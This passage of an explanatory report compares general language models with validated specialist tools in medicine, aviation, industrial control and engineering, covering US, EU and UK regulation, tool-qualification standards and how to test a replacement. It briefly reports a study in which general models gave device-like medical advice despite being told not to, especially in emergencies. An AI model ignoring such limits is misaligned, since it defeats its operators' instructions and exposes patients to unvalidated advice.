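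The argument for narrow systems is therefore strongest for tasks that people can define precisely, such as calculating a dose or the stress in a beam. It is much weaker for diagnosing a patient with five vague symptoms, since no existing tool has a full specification for that either. With absorption, a general model can discuss the case while a separate calculator sends the dose straight to the doctor's screen, so that the model cannot change it.

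### Where no specialist help is available

Strict demands for evidence can also lead to deaths. Despite their doubts about software, Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot could reduce risk because human surgeons make many errors. It could also operate in places no surgeon can reach. The same reasoning applies to a clinic with no specialist, and in NOHARM even the weakest language model did better than doing nothing.

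By the rule of three, the evidence a general model needs depends on how often the alternative fails. Suppose staff at a remote clinic miss a serious condition in 30% of the patients who have it. If the model catches it in nine out of nine such patients, the clinic can be 95% confident that the model misses fewer than 30%. If the clinic instead had a specialist tool that missed 2%, the model would need about 150 successes in a row for the clinic to be equally confident that it misses fewer than 2%. Showing that the model was slightly better or worse than the tool would take thousands of cases.

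Nine patients are too few in practice, because they could hardly include children, pregnant women and people with several illnesses. The clinic also has to count false alarms, which may send people on long and expensive journeys, and false reassurance, which may keep people at home who would otherwise have gone to a hospital. A few hundred well-chosen cases might be enough to justify using the model at the clinic, but they would not justify cancelling a validated tool in a city.

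Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that society could accept less stringent requirements for some systems early in their working lives, provided that it treats this as a decision about acceptable risk and doesn't overstate the technical evidence. A remote clinic could follow this approach by telling patients that the model is unproven and recording their outcomes. If a specialist service later becomes available, the clinic should compare the model with it, because the case for using the model rested on having nothing better.

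## How safety rules treat a general model doing a specialist tool's job

Usually no rule requires a hospital to test a general model before using it to replace a specialist tool. Medical safety law mostly regulates products by the purpose their makers declare, so two products that give a doctor the same answer can face very different rules. A company that sells software for detecting diabetic retinopathy may need a trial and a regulator's permission, while a company whose general model answers the same question about the same photograph may need neither, because it never claimed that the model could detect the disease.

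### The gap in American law

The FDA has authority only over software functions that meet the legal definition of a device, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. Broadly, these are functions intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The agency can infer intent from a product's design and advertising as well as its label. But if a maker describes its model as a general assistant and tells users not to rely on it for diagnosis, the agency has little evidence of medical intent.

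In 2016, Congress narrowed the definition further by excluding some software that helps health professionals make decisions. To qualify for this exclusion, a function must meet four criteria:

1. It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as heart traces.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient, and does not replace the professional's judgement.
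4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

IDx-DR fails the first criterion because it reads photographs. A product that matches a patient's records to published guidelines and lists treatment options for a doctor could meet all four. If it gave the same list to the patient, it would fail the third.

The FDA explains how it applies these criteria in its January guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because a doctor is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. The FDA also recommends that makers describe the data behind their software and the results of any validation studies. A general model stays outside the rules because its maker claims no medical use for it.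 If the maker declared it a tool for doctors, it would struggle to meet the criteria, since it accepts images, answers urgent questions and has no validation for most of its possible uses.

The new guidance narrows the gap between specialist and general products by reducing what specialist vendors have to prove compared with the 2022 version. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) explain that the FDA used to treat any software that gave a risk score for a specific disease as a device. The agency now says it will not enforce the rules against some functions that give a single recommendation, provided that only one answer is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. A program that predicts future heart attacks and strokes from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can benefit, but one that predicts them for the next 24 hours cannot.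 Gonzalez and Newberger point out that nobody knows where the limit lies between the two. They also worry about risk scores that reach doctors without proper validation.

Another way to avoid device rules is to sell a product for "general wellness". In January the FDA also widened this category to include some wearables that estimate blood pressure or blood glucose, as long as their makers avoid medical claims. Makers must still validate any values that resemble clinical ones. Many ordinary blood pressure monitors lack validation, so buyers may find it hard to tell which wearables comply. Mental health apps already use the wellness route, and the FDA told its advisers in a briefing that it had not reviewed most of those on sale. Woebot's maker had tried to get FDA authorization instead.

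### Device-like answers from general models

*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether two popular language models would give the kind of advice that the FDA regulates when it comes from a device. Both readily did so across a range of scenarios. According to Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, they did so even when the researchers had told them not to, and most often in simulated emergencies. The FDA's guidance restricts decision-support software most when decisions are urgent.

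The study examined what type of advice the models gave, not whether it was accurate, and both models are now old. But it shows that a disclaimer, or even a direct instruction, may not keep a general model within its stated purpose.

A product built on a language model can pass FDA review if its maker restricts it enough. McGuireWoods reports that UpDoc received clearance in December 2025 for what the company calls the first medical software with a language model that talks to patients. UpDoc did not announce the clearance until June 2026, and the product was evidently missing from the count of FDA-listed AI devices that found no language models as late as September. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the product as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, supervised by a clinician, which makes it a form of absorption.

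### European and British rules

EU medical-device law also depends on the purpose a manufacturer states in its labels, instructions and promotional material. It has no equivalent of the American exclusion for doctors' decision-support software. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally at least class IIa, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. *A future role for health applications of large language models* argues that language-model products with a medical purpose have particular difficulty meeting these rules, because their output varies, their reasoning is hard to explain and they sometimes invent facts.

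| Product and declared purpose | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Software that detects disease in retinal photographs | Device | Device |
| Tool that gives doctors treatment options for a patient, with sources | Not a device if it meets all four criteria | Usually a device |
| Symptom checker that tells patients how urgently to seek care | Device, though the FDA may choose not to enforce its rules | Device |
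| General model with no declared medical purpose | Usually not a device | Usually not a device |

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and adequate accuracy. These were due to start applying in 2026, but an amending law postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

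- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, a group that includes software for triaging emergency patients.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

Makers of general models have separate duties, such as documenting their models, and makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. Since 2 December 2026, a further rule on marking AI-generated content has covered systems already on sale before August, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. None of these rules requires a maker to measure how often its model misses retinopathy.

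The AI Act partly addresses how a system is actually used. Anyone who changes the purpose of a general AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the legal duties of its provider. A hospital that set up a general chatbot to triage emergency patients could become responsible for producing evidence that the chatbot's maker never did. It is less clear how this rule would apply to an individual doctor who types a patient's symptoms into a chatbot on a phone.

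Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) took a similar position to the American one. Its *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) explains that a language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer intends it only for general use and makes no medical claims. A developer who adapts or promotes it for medicine will probably have to follow device rules.

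The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), an independent body that the MHRA set up, published its recommendations in September, and the government has yet to respond. The commission concluded that current approaches suit products that change little and are easy to assess at one point in time, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. Its main proposal, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates, is that a new model start work under close supervision and tight limits, and gain fuller authorization as evidence of its safety accumulates. The commission also wants continuous monitoring, public safety records and stronger enforcement powers. Staged authorization could suit a model whose maker seeks approval, but it doesn't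 address models whose makers never apply.

### Proposals to regulate by actual use

Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that the FDA should treat ChatGPT Health as a medical device because its intended use already includes diagnosing symptoms and referring patients, and it has no real safeguards against people using it for this on a large scale. Their argument is strongest for a service designed specifically for health questions. It is harder to extend to ordinary ChatGPT, which receives medical questions among many others, because if occasional medical use made a product a device, search engines and word processors might count too.

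In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which includes some ideas for regulating software based on what it does. According to Innolitics, the paper places each function on a grid. One axis measures how independently the function acts, from giving information to treating a patient without supervision. The other measures the harm a wrong output could cause. Advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high, even though both only provide information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make the chest pain advice any less directive.

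The FDA would then assess a product somewhat as medical boards assess doctors, with standardized tests followed by evaluation in realistic settings. The proposed tests cover several weaknesses that researchers have found in general models, including whether the product adjusts doses for kidney function, whether its answers stay consistent when questions are repeated or reworded, how confident it is on uncertain topics, and whether it recognizes an emergency as a conversation develops. Telling every user to go to hospital would also count as a failure.

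However, the paper does not settle which products would have to take these tests. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper leaves open whether a given function is a device at all. The FDA also says the paper is not a policy proposal, and Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years. A general model could therefore have the functions in the top right corner of the grid without the grid applying to it.

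*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) identifies another omission. Manufacturers normally derive pass marks from a written statement of what the product must do, but the paper does not explain how to write one for a product whose outputs vary. Without that statement, a developer could run all the proposed tests and still have no principled way to judge whether the results were good enough.

### The case against tighter rules

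The most direct drawback of safety review is delay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warned the FDA that badly calibrated rules could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) gives the example of Doctronic, an AI service that renews prescriptions for $4. A long review of such a service harms people who can't afford a doctor's visit, even if the review finds nothing wrong.

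Rules based on actual use could also remove help that people already have. If the maker of a general model became liable for every medical answer, it might make the model refuse all medical questions. People with a specialist nearby would lose little, but patients at a remote clinic could have only guesswork to rely on.

Compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies. A $5 million trial adds $5 per user for a product with a million users and $500 per user for one with 10,000. But loose rules can also favour large companies. Gonzalez and Newberger recall that small, cautious companies would ask the FDA about products similar to those large technology firms were already selling, and learn that theirs counted as devices. A small vendor that follows the rules is at a disadvantage when competing with a general model that escapes them.

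The Chamber also objects to sharp boundaries between risk categories, because companies may design products around a boundary instead of reducing the risk. The criticism is reasonable but applies at least as well to current law, which lets a company avoid most of the burden by leaving out one sentence about medical use. The Chamber's request that the FDA stop presuming patient-facing products are riskier is less convincing, because members of the public did poorly with chatbots in Bean and colleagues' study.

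Paragon Health Institute has a narrower proposal. It would limit special monitoring to devices whose output is unpredictable and could cause meaningful harm, and leave the rest to existing safety processes. This would exempt most fracture detectors and dose calculators from special monitoring. It would clearly cover general models used for treatment advice, if the law counted them as devices.

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments on its paper, with widely differing advice.

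### How engineering standards classify tools

Engineering standards start from the damage a tool could do if it made an error and nobody noticed, so the job an engineer gives the tool matters more than the maker's description of it.

Aviation's main software standard, DO-178C, has a companion for tools, DO-330. A developer has to qualify a tool only if it replaces or reduces a required activity and nobody verifies its output. The level of qualification, from TQL-1 (most demanding) to TQL-5 (least demanding), depends on the tool's role and on what would happen if the flight software failed.

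| Tool's role | Catastrophic failure | Hazardous failure | Major failure | Minor failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes part of the flight software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks the software, and its results justify skipping other work too | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Checks the software | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A code generator such as the one in SCADE faces stricter requirements than a checking tool because it can introduce a fault into the aircraft, while a checking tool can only miss one that is already there.

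IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, sorts tools in a similar way. Class T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that ends up in the running software. Class T2 tools test or check the software, so they could miss a fault. Class T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that becomes part of the running software. A general model can belong to all three classes if an engineer uses it to edit a requirements document, write tests and write code.

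For T3 tools, the standard calls for evidence from testing, a record of successful use, or both that the tool behaves as documented. Without that evidence, engineers need other effective ways to control the faults the tool might introduce. A new version also needs qualification, but engineers can reuse the old evidence if they can show that the new version is unlikely to contain significant unknown faults. This is easier to show for a compiler update with six listed bug fixes than for a retrained language model.

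Medical devices have their own software standard, IEC 62304. It includes rules for "software of unknown provenance", which covers ready-made components that nobody developed for a medical device, and older ones without adequate development records. A general model inside a device fits this description well. Depending on how much harm the software could cause, the device maker has to:

- state what it needs the component to do
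- record exactly which version it uses
- review the component's published faults
- consider how a failure could hurt a patient.

These rules allow unfamiliar components but are written for ones that stay the same until the device maker replaces them. The FDA noted in a 2024 briefing that generative products may send questions to models that change often and are not devices themselves. The maker of such a product may not know that the model has changed.

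### Why a general model is hard to qualify

Suppose an aircraft supplier wants a general model to turn diagrams of a brake controller into flight code, without checking the code afterwards. A failure could be catastrophic, so the model would need qualification at TQL-1. The supplier would have to work through four steps:

1. **Define what the tool must do.** The maker of an ordinary code generator can list every symbol that may appear in a diagram and the code it should produce. The supplier could restrict the general model to the same diagrams, but it would still need to specify the prompt and show that nothing else in the input could change the result.
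2. **Fix the configuration.** The evidence covers one version with particular settings. The provider of an online model may update or withdraw it, while an aircraft can stay in service for 30 years. The supplier could instead run a downloadable model on its own computers and keep a copy, but would give up later improvements.
3. **Show how the tool meets each requirement.** At TQL-1, this means tracing every requirement through the tool's design to its source code, and testing that code thoroughly. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, and nobody can point to the ones that implement a given requirement.
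4. **Repeat the work after a change.** With conventional software, engineers can often show that a change affects only certain functions. Retraining can alter a language model's answer to any prompt.

Freezing the model solves the second problem and postpones the fourth, but the third remains, so a general model that never changed would still be a poor candidate for TQL-1.

Under DO-178C, the supplier can avoid qualifying the model by verifying its output. Engineers would review and test the model's code against the requirements just as they would a colleague's.

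Using a general model to write code and then verifying that code in full is safe, but it saves less money than using a qualified code generator. Suppose programmers on a hypothetical project spend 100 hours writing code and 300 hours verifying it. A general model that cuts the writing to five hours reduces the total from 400 hours to 305. A qualified generator that also lets the team skip 200 hours of verification reduces it to 105. Unless verification becomes much cheaper, the specialist tool keeps a large advantage for this kind of work.

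Qualified checking tools can provide some of that saving. A tool that automates part of the verification must itself be qualified, but only at TQL-4 or TQL-5, and aerospace companies already use many such tools. A general model could write the code and a qualified analyser could check it for certain faults, but the analyser would replace only the checks it was qualified to perform. For example, a tool that measures test coverage can confirm that the tests exercised every line of code, but not that their expected results were right. If the general model wrote both the code and the tests, it may have misread a requirement the same way in both.

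Most building design has no comparable system for qualifying tools. The engineer who signs a calculation is responsible for it, whether the numbers came from an established solver, a spreadsheet or a chatbot. A structural firm that wanted similar protection would have to adopt it voluntarily, for example by using a verified solver to recalculate anything a general model produced.

### Industrial control systems

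Power stations, waterworks and chemical plants run on operational technology, the computers and controllers that open valves and start pumps. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. This voluntary guidance has four main principles: understand the risks of AI, decide whether it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and ensure the system can fail safely.

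The agencies strongly advise against letting language models make safety decisions in these systems. They prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent route into the control network. They also want operators to be able to bypass the AI and to keep the skills to run the plant without it.

A general model could read vibration data and warn that a pump bearing is wearing out. If the model is wrong, the plant wastes an inspection or the pump fails earlier than expected. A separate shutdown system, which the model cannot alter, would still stop the process if the pressure rose too high. The FAA's limits on cockpit tablets take the same approach.

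The advice leaves a less visible risk. An engineer might ask a chatbot what pressure should trigger the shutdown and then enter the answer by hand. The model would have no connection to the plant, but its mistake could still disable the last safeguard. Plant operators therefore need rules about where safety settings come from as well as about network access.

### What to show before retiring a validated tool

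No regulator has published a complete procedure for replacing a validated tool with a general model, but a hospital could assemble most of one from the FDA's discussion paper and other proposals.

Anyone replacing a specialist tool with a general model would begin by writing an intended use at least as precise as the old tool's, specifying the patients, images and model version it covers. They would also need to list everything the old tool did. IDx-DR rejects photographs it cannot analyze, so a replacement that detected disease equally well but gave results for blurred images would be worse.

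The next step is parallel running, which the FDA's paper calls shadow deployment. The general model processes real cases while the old tool still guides care, and staff treating the patients don't see the model's answers. This exposes the model to local cameras, unusual patients and incomplete records without putting anyone at risk. Parallel running cannot show how doctors will respond to the model's advice, so the hospital would need a supervised trial afterwards.

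When a question has no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing a product with a panel of clinicians or with a "median clinician in practice". That standard would be too low for a hospital that already owns a specialist tool that does better. For example, a general model that caught 75% of retinopathy cases would beat the eye specialists in the studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cited, but miss about twice as many cases as IDx-DR.

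The hospital should therefore run a non-inferiority test against the old tool. Before seeing any results, it decides how much worse the new tool can be and still be acceptable. The new tool passes only if the data rule out a larger shortfall.

Suppose the hospital will accept at most one extra miss per 100 patients with the disease. Both tools read the same 1,000 scans showing the disease. The old tool misses 20 and the general model misses 25, including ten that both miss. The model's miss rate is half a percentage point higher, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 points lower to 1.5 points higher. An ordinary comparison would find no significant difference, but the model fails the non-inferiority test because the true difference could exceed one point. With four times as many scans and the same proportions, the upper limit would fall to just under one point and the model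 would pass.

Severe errors and errors affecting vulnerable groups each need their own limits, or a model could pass by doing better on easy cases. Each later version should also be compared with the original tool, not just with the version before it. If five successive versions were each allowed to miss half a percentage point more cases than the one before, the fifth could miss 2.5 points more than the original tool.

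The hospital needs a contract that lets it stay on a tested version for a reasonable time and requires the provider to give notice before changing it. The FDA has suggested a voluntary confidential file in which model developers could record such commitments for device makers to cite, though it acknowledges that developers have little incentive to take part. Innolitics has proposed repeating a fixed set of tests every night to detect unannounced changes. It sells services of this kind, but the idea is sound if the test cases stay private and include the rare, dangerous ones.

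After the switch, monitoring would replace the trial. The FDA's options include repeating the original tests, having independent clinicians review a sample of real answers, and watching for gradual changes in performance. It has also asked whether strong monitoring could justify approving products with less evidence beforehand. Innolitics favours this approach because a study before launch covers only one version and can bankrupt a small company. Lenz observes that the FDA has been reluctant to accept similar arrangements in practice. A hospital giving up a validated tool has little reason to accept less evidence beforehand, since its patients already have a safer option while the evidence accumulates.

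Finally, the hospital needs to be able to return to the old tool. It could keep a small licence for it, continue to use it on a sample of cases, and make sure some staff can still operate it. It should also decide beforehand what would trigger a return, such as a single missed case of a particular kind or a miss rate above a set limit. If managers wait until a problem appears to decide, they may find reasons to delay.

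An engineering firm would follow a similar procedure, but it has less reason to retire its old tool, because a solver it already owns costs little to run and can check every new calculation rather than just a sample. Before relying on a general model without that check, the firm would need to test it on problems with known answers, including impossible ones, and on the drawings and incomplete briefs of real projects. It should also archive the prompts, model version and calculations, because someone may need to reassess the building decades after the provider has withdrawn the model.

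### Who would pay

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups have asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. The groups argue that developers are best placed to evaluate their own products. That is true of general performance, and a developer can spread the cost of evaluation over all its customers. But only the hospital can see how a model performs with its own patients and staff, so some local testing is unavoidable.

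A large hospital could often pay for this from what it saves. Suppose it reads 100,000 scans a year, and the old tool costs $15 per scan while the general model costs $5. Switching completely would save $1 million a year. Keeping the old tool on 5% of the scans would cost $75,000, plus the time of the specialists who review disagreements. A clinic with 1,000 scans a year would save only $10,000, which might not cover even a small study. Public health systems are short of people as well as money. When the British commission published its report, Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, said the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the necessary scale.

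The law also discourages makers of general models from funding the most useful evidence. A company that paid for a retinopathy trial and advertised the result would be making a medical claim, which could bring its model under device rules. Rivals that made no such claim could still sell to the same clinics. A national health service or a group of hospitals could instead commission one independent trial and share the results, so that each member would pay only for a short shadow run on its own patients.
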